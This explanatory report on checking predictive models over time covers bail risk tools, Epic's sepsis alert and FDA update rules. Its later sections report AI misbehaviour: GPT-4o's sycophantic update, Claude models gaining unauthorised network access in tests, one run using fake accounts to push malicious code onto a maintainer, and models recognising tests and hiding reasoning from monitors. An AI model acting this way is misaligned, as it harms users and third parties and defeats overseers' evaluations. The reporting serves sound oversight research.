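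This works only if cases are assigned to judges at random, the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, and judges affect the outcome only through the decision to release. A judge who releases more people but also orders more supervision breaks the last condition. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) checks such assumptions on Philadelphia bail data that Stevenson had used to study whether detention leads to more convictions. The test rejected the assumptions for three of four types of offence, but not when all cases were pooled. Because pooling can hide a failure, a reviewer should run the check within each type of case.

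No judge in the example released the remaining 40 people, so their risk is still unknown. The reviewer can report bounds instead of a single figure. If none of the 40 would have reoffended, the rate for all 200 is 37%, and if all of them would have, it is 57%. The true rate is 50%. If the reviewer had only the strict judge's results, the bounds would be 17.5% and 67.5%.

The same arithmetic applies to Bernalillo County, where released people committed new offences in 4,291 of 22,387 cases. Without further assumptions, the data establish only that the rate could be anywhere from 13% to 44% if judges had also released people in the 9,901 cases without release. If the detained people were on average at least as risky as the released ones, the lower bound rises to 19%.

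Researchers can learn more from a randomised trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes one in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw the PSA at a bail hearing. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying a deposit.

Suppose a trial randomly provides the score in 1,000 hearings and withholds it in another 1,000, and judges release 700 people in each group. With the score, 140 of the released people fail, and without it 154 do. Because assignment is random, the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would fail if released. Judges who saw the score must therefore have detained about 14 more of those people, and about 14 fewer people who would have done fine. This comparison doesn't require knowing how many people in total would have failed if released, but it assumes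 that the score affects outcomes only through the judge's decision. In the real trial, seeing the PSA did not make judges' bail decisions more accurate.

The trial tests whether the score helps judges. It doesn't show what the detained people would have done if released, so we can't use it to check whether a 4 still indicates the same risk as before. Repeat arrests are also hard to analyze. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) points out that people entered the trial a second time only if police rearrested them, which could depend on the judge's first decision. Earlier analyses of the trial used only first arrests.

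In a 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising by decision-maker, so that some have access to the model and others do not. Randomising by judge would also keep a judge who sees scores in half her cases from applying what she learns to the rest, but a county with five judges has too few to compare. A court cannot jail people at random to see what they would have done. It could withhold court reminders from a small random group to measure risk without them, but this would lead to missed court dates and arrest warrants for people in that group.

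The easiest step is to record each person's release decision, conditions, reminders, number of hearings and days spent in the community. A reviewer can then compare people who had the same score and the same treatment. Severson and colleagues adjusted for monitoring level and time in the community, and higher scores were still associated with more failures. But such records cannot show why a judge chose strict conditions for one person and not for another with the same score. If the reason was a risk that nobody recorded, strict conditions will look less effective than they are.

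### California's three-year rule

The California Legislature's *SB 36* (2019) requires local agencies to validate their pretrial tools at least once every three years, using their own most recent data or, if that is unavailable, data from a similar part of the state. The law defines validation as measuring how accurately the tool assesses the risks of missed court dates and new offences, and whether it has any disparate effect or bias by gender, race or ethnicity. Agencies must publish the items, the weights and the validation studies, and may choose only tools for which they can do so. That would rule out a tool whose vendor kept its weights secret, as Northpointe did with COMPAS.

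The law sets no minimum accuracy and no required response if an agency's tool fails. The yearly statistics it requires from the Judicial Council, the policymaking body of the state's courts, also have the missing-outcome problem, because they report the percentage of *released* people at each risk level who attend court and stay free of new charges. But the council must also publish how often judges depart from the tool's recommendation, and outcomes by level of supervision, which give reviewers part of the record of actions they need.

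The 2019 text set the first deadline at 1 January 2021, while the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page gives 1 July 2021. For the first round, the Judicial Council itself validated four tools, including the PSA, on data from October 2019 to December 2020. The California Courts Newsroom's *Pretrial Programs Released More Defendants Before Trial, Decreased Rearrest Rates* reports that the tools accurately estimated risk. But most of that period fell in the pandemic, when courts worked more slowly and people had more time in which to miss a court date.

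Some counties have since done their own studies. Sacramento County Probation's *SB 36 County PSA Validation* (2022) added a year of data, extending coverage to January 2022. Yolo County's probation department hired RDA Consulting, which studied another tool in *Ohio Risk Assessment System Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Study* (2024). The law allows both arrangements because it does not require an independent reviewer.

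All 58 of the state's trial courts now use pretrial tools, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026), and 53 counties run court-date reminders. Reminders have spread since the first validations, and courts have been trying to resolve cases faster. Both changes should reduce missed dates at every score. A county that revalidates its tool on recent data may well find that the tool overpredicts missed dates. Without a record of who received a reminder, the county won't know whether to recalibrate the tool or attribute the difference to the reminders.

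## The Epic sepsis alert, tested by outsiders, switched off and rebuilt

A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient developed the condition that a model predicted, so it can check the model on last month's patients. Its records system also keeps scores, treatments and outcomes together, so reviewers avoid the kind of search for release logs that delayed the New Mexico studies. Even so, Epic Systems' sepsis model was already in use at hundreds of US hospitals when University of Michigan researchers published a large test of it in June 2021.

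Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in deaths, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). Epic includes a sepsis prediction model in its electronic health record software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems bought in 2021. The first version, released in 2018, was a logistic model that Epic had developed and validated on 405,000 patient encounters. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from data such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. If the score reaches a threshold, staff get an alert.

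Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan test, told Contagion (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*, 2021) that it was hard to know how much to trust a confidential information sheet when the developer alone decided what went into it.

### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

The researchers studied 27,697 adult inpatients at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

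| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All | 38,455 |
| With sepsis | 2,552 |
| With sepsis, alert | 843 |
| With sepsis, no alert | 1,709 |
| Without sepsis, alert | 6,128 |

The model's AUC was 0.63. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors had already recognized most of those cases. Of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

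Epic answered that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning a hospital should do first. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic described a cut-point of 6 as suitable for a rapid response team that wants to cast a wide net, and a higher one as better for ward doctors and nurses. A higher cut-point would have produced fewer alerts, but it would have missed even more than 67% of the cases, and it could not have raised the AUC, which covers every possible cut-point. Epic also said that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients, and claimed that the model could detect sepsis up to four hours before a clinician.

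The dispute over definitions matters more. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted hospital stays billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

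To see why the timing has such a large effect, suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics, the patient's score jumps at 10:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at noon. A test that uses every score before noon counts the jump as a warning nearly two hours early, even though the doctor had already ordered treatment. Version 1 was especially prone to this because antibiotics were among its inputs.

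*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* summarises a second Michigan study, published in 2024, that measured the effect. The model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers used all its scores, 63% when they used only scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when they used only scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures look like AUCs, in which case 53% is barely better than guessing. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) concluded that the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment.

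The model did little better at other hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled tests of version 1 on 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65. The AUC at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and was lowest at the two where sepsis was most common.

### Switched off in April 2020

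The University of Michigan's hospital had already turned the alert off once, more than a year before the first test was published. Nurses had reported that it was firing too often, and the committee that governed the hospital's clinical AI stopped the alerts between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter co-written by the committee's chair, explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that would have been a warning sign in 2019 was now often a symptom of the virus. As with RoC*RoI, a uniform correction would not have been enough, because the errors would have been concentrated among patients with a fever.

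Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked whether the nurses' impression matched the numbers. They counted at most one alert per patient per day at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, and lined up the counts by the week of the first COVID-19 case:

| Weeks since first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
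|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column occurred because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the healthier patients had gone. If the same 953 patients had set off alerts in a hospital population of 6,634, the share would have been 14%. The rest of the rise, to 21%, came from a 43% increase in daily alerts since before the pandemic.

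The researchers did not test whether the extra alerts were wrong, and some may have been right, since many COVID-19 patients were gravely ill. But a hospital can count alerts every day, because counting them requires no outcome data. The share of patients with an alert had stayed between 9% and 10% for eight weeks. A program tracking that share could have flagged the change a week or two after the first case, though someone would still have had to find the cause.

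The Dutch probation service took seven months to pause OxRec after inspectors warned it. Michigan had a committee with the authority to act and nurses who saw the fault on every shift, and its doctors could still diagnose sepsis without the alert. The hospital later resumed using version 1 for alerts, then changed to version 2 in late 2024.

Finlayson's group also suggest remedies for different kinds of change. They advise recalibrating the model if a disease becomes more or less common, and retraining it if necessary. They also advise retraining if a hospital adopts new diagnostic codes that do not map onto the old ones. For a new disease or another sudden shock, the remedy depends on the cause, and may be to switch the model off for a time.

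### The rebuilt model

According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. Version 2 replaces the logistic formula with gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It also defines sepsis by the international Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and a measured decline in organ function.

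A hospital can retrain version 2 on its own patients. At Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, Epic set the model's design and list of inputs. Dutta and colleagues then matched those inputs to the hospitals' data fields and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023.

Three groups of researchers published tests in 2026:

| Study | Stays | Retrained locally | AUC per stay | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
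|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* | 227,091 in four health systems | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 at Mass General Brigham | Yes | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* | 31,951 at Tufts Medicine | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

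(Each study chose its own cut-point, so the last two columns are not directly comparable between rows.)

The new version is clearly better than the old one. In the four-system study, the old model ran in the background on the same patients, and its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84. With both models set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the patients the old model flagged had sepsis, about half the share for the new model.

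Michigan had the lowest AUC of the four systems, 0.82. The new model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who became septic before that. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

An alert threshold that works in one hospital can fail in another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Epic recommends 25 for a first evaluation, which would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory. Each hospital therefore has to set its threshold using its own outcomes.

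How much local retraining helps is less certain. The AUC at Tufts, which used the standard model, falls within the range of AUCs at the hospitals that retrained theirs. None of the three studies compared the standard and retrained versions on the same patients, a comparison a hospital would need before deciding whether retraining is worth the work.

### One score per stay, or one every 15 minutes

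The AUCs in the table use one score per hospital stay. At Tufts, this was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. A nurse instead sees an alert during the stay and has to decide then whether the patient is about to become septic.

Tuttle and colleagues therefore also tested the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the share of alerts that were correct from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. They also simulated a common remedy for too many alerts, silencing the alert for eight hours after it fires. The AUC was then 0.53, because early false alarms had silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

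The other two studies also graded individual predictions and got much higher AUCs, from 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within the next 4 to 12 hours. Local retraining may explain some of the difference, and the method probably explains some too. Tuttle's group calculated an AUC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so they compared only patients who had been in hospital equally long. Most sepsis at Tufts began in the first 12 hours, when scores also tend to be high. Pooling all hours counts that pattern in the model's favor, even though nurses already know that new arrivals are at greater risk.

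Too many false alerts can make a model useless regardless of its AUC. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the sepsis alerts they received in 2023.

The definition of sepsis still affects the results. Dutta and colleagues graded the same scores against three official definitions, which counted between 1.2% and 2.9% of stays as sepsis, and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. That spread of 0.09 is smaller than the gap of at least 0.13 between Epic's and Michigan's figures for version 1, so differences in definition alone may not have explained the original dispute.

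Sepsis-3 also counts a case only if a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help create the case it predicted. Staff saw the alerts in the four-system study, but recorded sepsis did not become more common after the switch. At Mass General Brigham and Tufts, the model ran silently, with its scores hidden from staff. Its AUCs were similar, which suggests that this effect was small. A silent run is inexpensive for a hospital and takes only a few months, but a court that hid its scores for the same purpose would wait much longer for results.

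In August 2025, three years after version 2 came out, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### Whether some kinds of model drift faster

Dutta and colleagues found no decline in version 2's weekly accuracy between March and August 2024, but that period is too short to say much about drift. A study of acute kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals covered a much longer period. According to Van Calster and colleagues, Davis and colleagues used data from patients admitted in 2003 to build several kinds of model, including logistic regression, random forests (which average many decision trees) and neural networks, then tested them on admissions up to 2012.

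The AUC stayed at about 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated risk over the years, while the share of patients who developed a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting the 2003 rate would have overestimated the final rate by 24%. As with EuroSCORE, the patients also became older and sicker, with more diabetes and cancer.

So a change in the base rate affects complex models too. They seem to drift faster than simple ones in some cases but not in others. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients, while the slopes of two tree-based methods were between 0.88 and 0.93. These errors are small, because with a slope of 0.9 and no other error, a predicted risk of 5% corresponds to an actual risk of 6.6%. In another study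 in the review, of deaths among dialysis patients, logistic regression was the badly calibrated model, with a slope as high as 1.57.

*Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, an October 2026 review, concludes that using few inputs and recalibrating locally help a kidney model work in a new hospital more than a complex design does. This evidence is about moving models between hospitals, not how they perform over time, but it is a reason not to assume that version 2 will keep performing well just because it is more sophisticated.

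### Updates approved in advance

Regular retraining creates a problem for regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device as its maker describes it, and a significant change can require a new application. A maker that wanted to retrain a model every year would have to apply every year or keep using the old version.

The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which the maker submits with the original application. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require a new application.

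Suppose the maker of a sepsis alert wants to retrain it yearly. Its plan might allow new training data from the past 12 months but no new inputs, and require the retrained model to catch at least 60% of cases in a later group of patients with no more false alerts than the current version. The retrained model can go live only if it meets both requirements. Adding doctors' notes as an input would fall outside the plan.

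The FDA published a draft of its guidance for AI devices in April 2023, finalized it in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The FDA's page for *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lists the August version as final. The guidance makes recommendations, and the law firm Knobbe Martens points out that it creates no legally enforceable duties.

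A plan removes the wait for a new authorisation, which is one reason to leave an old model in place. It applies only to products that go through the FDA, and it does not require hospitals to install the update. Its value also depends on the test the maker writes into it. If Epic had promised in 2018 to keep version 1's AUC above 0.76, measured against billing codes and including scores from after doctors had acted, the model might have passed every year.

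## General-purpose AI models, which lack a record of outcomes

A sepsis alert and a recidivism tool each predict one event, so a reviewer knows which outcome to look up later. Developers train language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on huge amounts of text and then on examples of good answers. The same model may draft a letter for one person and advise another about chest pain. An agent is a language model that also acts, for instance by running code or sending messages, often through many steps without a person checking each one. Because a language model has no single outcome to check, nobody can calculate an AUC or a calibration slope for the model as a whole.

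Some uses of a general-purpose model can still have a record of outcomes. If a probation officer asks a language model for the chance that a man will be rearrested within two years, the answer is a risk score, and a reviewer can compare it with his later arrests, as with OxRec. But when someone asks whether to leave a job, the model gives a page of text, and nobody records what happens next.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

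In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic, and started withdrawing the update four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The cause lay in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns to produce responses that score highly on a set of reward signals. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

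The update went through four kinds of check before release:

| Check | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Did not stop the release |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testing | Staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |

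The A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured approval, and people tend to approve of being flattered. User ratings had also gone into the training, so OpenAI was partly testing the update for the approval it had been trained to get. Antibiotic orders caused a similar circularity in Epic's test of its first sepsis model.

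The only warning came from the expert testers. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had told the testers to look for it, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI went ahead with the release because its metrics were good, despite a few testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Recidivism researchers would call this too short a follow-up. A user who enjoys being agreed with on the first day may be worse off for it a month later.

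The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's first message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act this quickly because it had a working replacement ready. Speed mattered because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

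OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat problems with things like deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

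These changes are sensible, but OpenAI did not say what level of sycophancy would block a release. Its account also gives no figure for how much more the withdrawn version flattered people than the previous one did. The next decision will therefore again depend on how seriously managers take a tester who thinks something feels off.

### New versions arrive before the follow-up ends

The April release was the fifth major update to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. At that rate, a model would change about ten times during the two years it takes to learn whether someone has been rearrested. By the time a reviewer had the outcomes, nobody would be using the version that made the predictions.

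Outside testers must also keep up with frequent releases. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, less than three months later. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of its predecessor and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. The tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of its abilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days to run a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

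Those evaluations measure capability, meaning how difficult a task the model can complete. An agency that uses a model to help with decisions also needs to know whether the new version would decide the same cases differently, which it can test on a fixed set of old cases.

Suppose a court has 1,000 closed cases of people who were all released, so it knows who reoffended. It asks the old and new versions of a model to recommend release or detention in each case, and each version recommends release for 600 people. If only 450 people are in both groups, the new version would detain 150 people whom the old one would release, and release 150 whom the old one would detain. A reviewer who compared only the totals would miss these 300 changed recommendations.

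Some of those differences are noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently at different times. The court should therefore run the old version twice. If its two runs differ in 80 cases, the change of version probably accounts for most of the 300. The court can then compare outcomes. Suppose that 45 of the 150 people whom only the new version would release reoffended, compared with 30 of the 150 whom only the old version would release. The new version has done worse, but the gap is close to what chance alone could produce, so the court would want more cases before rejecting it.

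A risk tool's formula stays the same while the people it scores change, so the reviewer has to wait for new outcomes. When a general-purpose model is updated, the reviewer can compare the old and new versions right away on past cases whose outcomes are known. But past cases can't show whether the population has changed, and the model may have been trained on some of them. If newspapers or published rulings reported what a defendant did next, the model may be reproducing the outcome instead of predicting it. A court should therefore use unpublished cases, and ask its supplier to keep the old version available until the comparison is finished.

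### Failures too rare for a test to find

Sycophancy appeared in so many conversations that users noticed it within days. Other failures are rare and much more serious. In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

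Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard it was to count these cases. Staff first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which they thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting records for METR, they discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Because Claude did the reviewing, the count could still leave out failures that Claude doesn't recognise.

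Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 2% chance of including at least one incident, so a clean result is almost no evidence about such a failure. A tester would need about 140,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one.

The rate also depends heavily on the set-up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 the task of retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its usual practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%. Even 11% is thousands of times the rate in Anthropic's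 first search.

The two figures cover different models and somewhat different kinds of conduct, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much worse Mythos 5 was. Neither is a base rate for ordinary use, because in both cases the testers had switched off the public versions' safeguards. A prison system can count everyone it released last year and see how many were rearrested, but an AI developer has to decide which of its millions of transcripts count as opportunities for the failure, and that choice can change the rate by a factor of thousands.

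### Models that may recognise a test

A points table gives the same total for the same facts whether a court or a researcher uses it, but a language model may respond differently if something in the conversation suggests that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, or test awareness.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the runs it classifies as real and 2% of those it classifies as likely tests. If it classifies half of a reviewer's runs as likely tests, the reviewer measures a misbehavior rate of 11%. The next version has the same two underlying rates but classifies 96% of the reviewer's runs as likely tests. The measured rate falls to 2.7%, and the developer may well report an improvement. If each version classifies only 5% of users' requests as likely tests, both misbehave in about 19% of real situations.

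AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. The model may not have acted on that possibility, so the figure does not measure how inaccurate the test results were. The 96% figure is real, but the other numbers are invented.

The dispute over Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to distinguish the effects of better training from those of test awareness. In AISI's most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI and Anthropic later replayed the scenario with other Claude models, and the newer ones attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)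 reports that the two organisations disagree about which of these factors explains the improvement. The replays of Mythos 5 itself give slightly clearer evidence. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, which is evidence against the explanation that it thought the scenario was a game, unless it disbelieved what it was told.

Testers usually look for test awareness in a model's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem, but this evidence is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. A model may therefore recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind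 AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

The nearest equivalent to a hospital's silent run is to review samples of real use, where nothing marks the conversation as a test. But reviewers would need many samples to find a rare failure, and often couldn't know what a good outcome was.

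### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's second *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, includes a long section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". It also mentions that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter) relevant to chemical and biological risks. Like the Dutch software, the classifier had a fault that testing the model would not have exposed.

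Anthropic supports "low" by arguing that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its monitoring would probably limit the harm if it had. The second claim partly assumes that experience with earlier Claude models still applies, and the same kind of assumption failed for OSP/C. The report lists as limitations that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes and that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow.

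Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments.

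Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

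This last doubt matters even though the reviewers agreed with the conclusion. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the test never flags a safe model. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the test catches 90% of dangerous models, but only to about 7% if it catches 30% of them.

The reason METR agreed also means that its agreement will not hold for long. Successful safety training may also keep a slightly better model safe, but if a model is safe because it lacks some ability, the next version may have that ability. In June, METR had already failed to find the upper limit of what Mythos 5 could do. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models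 to do well on the published tests.

METR had much more access when it examined a different part of the same report, on how far AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give a METR team access similar to an employee's, under terms that did not cover the October review. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that models in use by mid-July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The October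 reviewers, who saw little, could publish everything they wrote.

### What carries over from recidivism research

A fixed cohort also works well for general-purpose models if the reviewer fixes a period instead of a model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. In a June progress report, METR (2026) judged regular assessments of a whole company more promising than an assessment of each model at release. A review of a period covers whatever versions were running and the safeguards around them, and its results have a clear date, as PATTERN's do when they cover everyone released in one year.

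Follow-up carries over less well to general-purpose models, because it depends on somebody noticing the outcome. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of the model had broken into a real system during a test in January, and nobody knew until August. The incident did not happen in public use, so it does not contradict METR's statement, but it shows that weeks without a known incident can mean that nobody has looked in the right place. With recidivism tools, a missing arrest record is at least a gap in a file that someone keeps.

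Recalibration cannot be applied to most uses of general-purpose models. A model that flatters people, for example, has no predicted rate to correct. OpenAI's change to the system prompt was the closest equivalent because it was quick and left the model's weights as they were, but nobody could calculate beforehand how large a change to make.

Language models allow one test that isn't possible in a recidivism study. A reviewer can change a single fact in a case file, such as the person's name or neighbourhood, and ask for the recommendation again. If the answer changes, the reviewer has found unequal treatment without waiting for an outcome, but the test doesn't show which answer was the better prediction. To find that out, an agency has to keep the model version, instructions, case file and answer for every decision, so that someone can later match them with what happened.

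## Who does the checking, with what access and under which laws

The result may depend on who matches those records with what happened. The best evidence comes from studies of tools that predict violence and other reoffending. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) pooled 104 samples, covering 30,165 people, from studies of nine common tools, including Static-99. In 12 of the samples, a designer of the tool was also an author of the study.

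The diagnostic odds ratio, a measure of accuracy, was 6.22 in studies by the tools' designers and 3.08 in independent studies. It is the odds that a person who reoffended had a moderate or high rating, divided by the same odds for a person who did not reoffend, so a tool with no predictive value gets 1. If 40% of the people who did not reoffend had a moderate or high rating in both kinds of study, the tools would have given such a rating to 81% of reoffenders in the designers' studies and 67% in the independent ones.

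The gap between designers' results and independent ones may have an innocent cause. Designers may train raters better, keep them closer to the manual, and test a tool on the kind of people they built it for. They may also leave disappointing studies unpublished. Singh and colleagues found that neither training nor agreement between raters accounted for the gap, but the test was weak because they could confirm rater training in only 37 samples and had agreement figures for only 56. Whether or not better training explains the gap, an agency should expect results closer to the independent figure, because its own staff will do the scoring. When staff scored PATTERN by hand, they got more than a fifth of the categories wrong.

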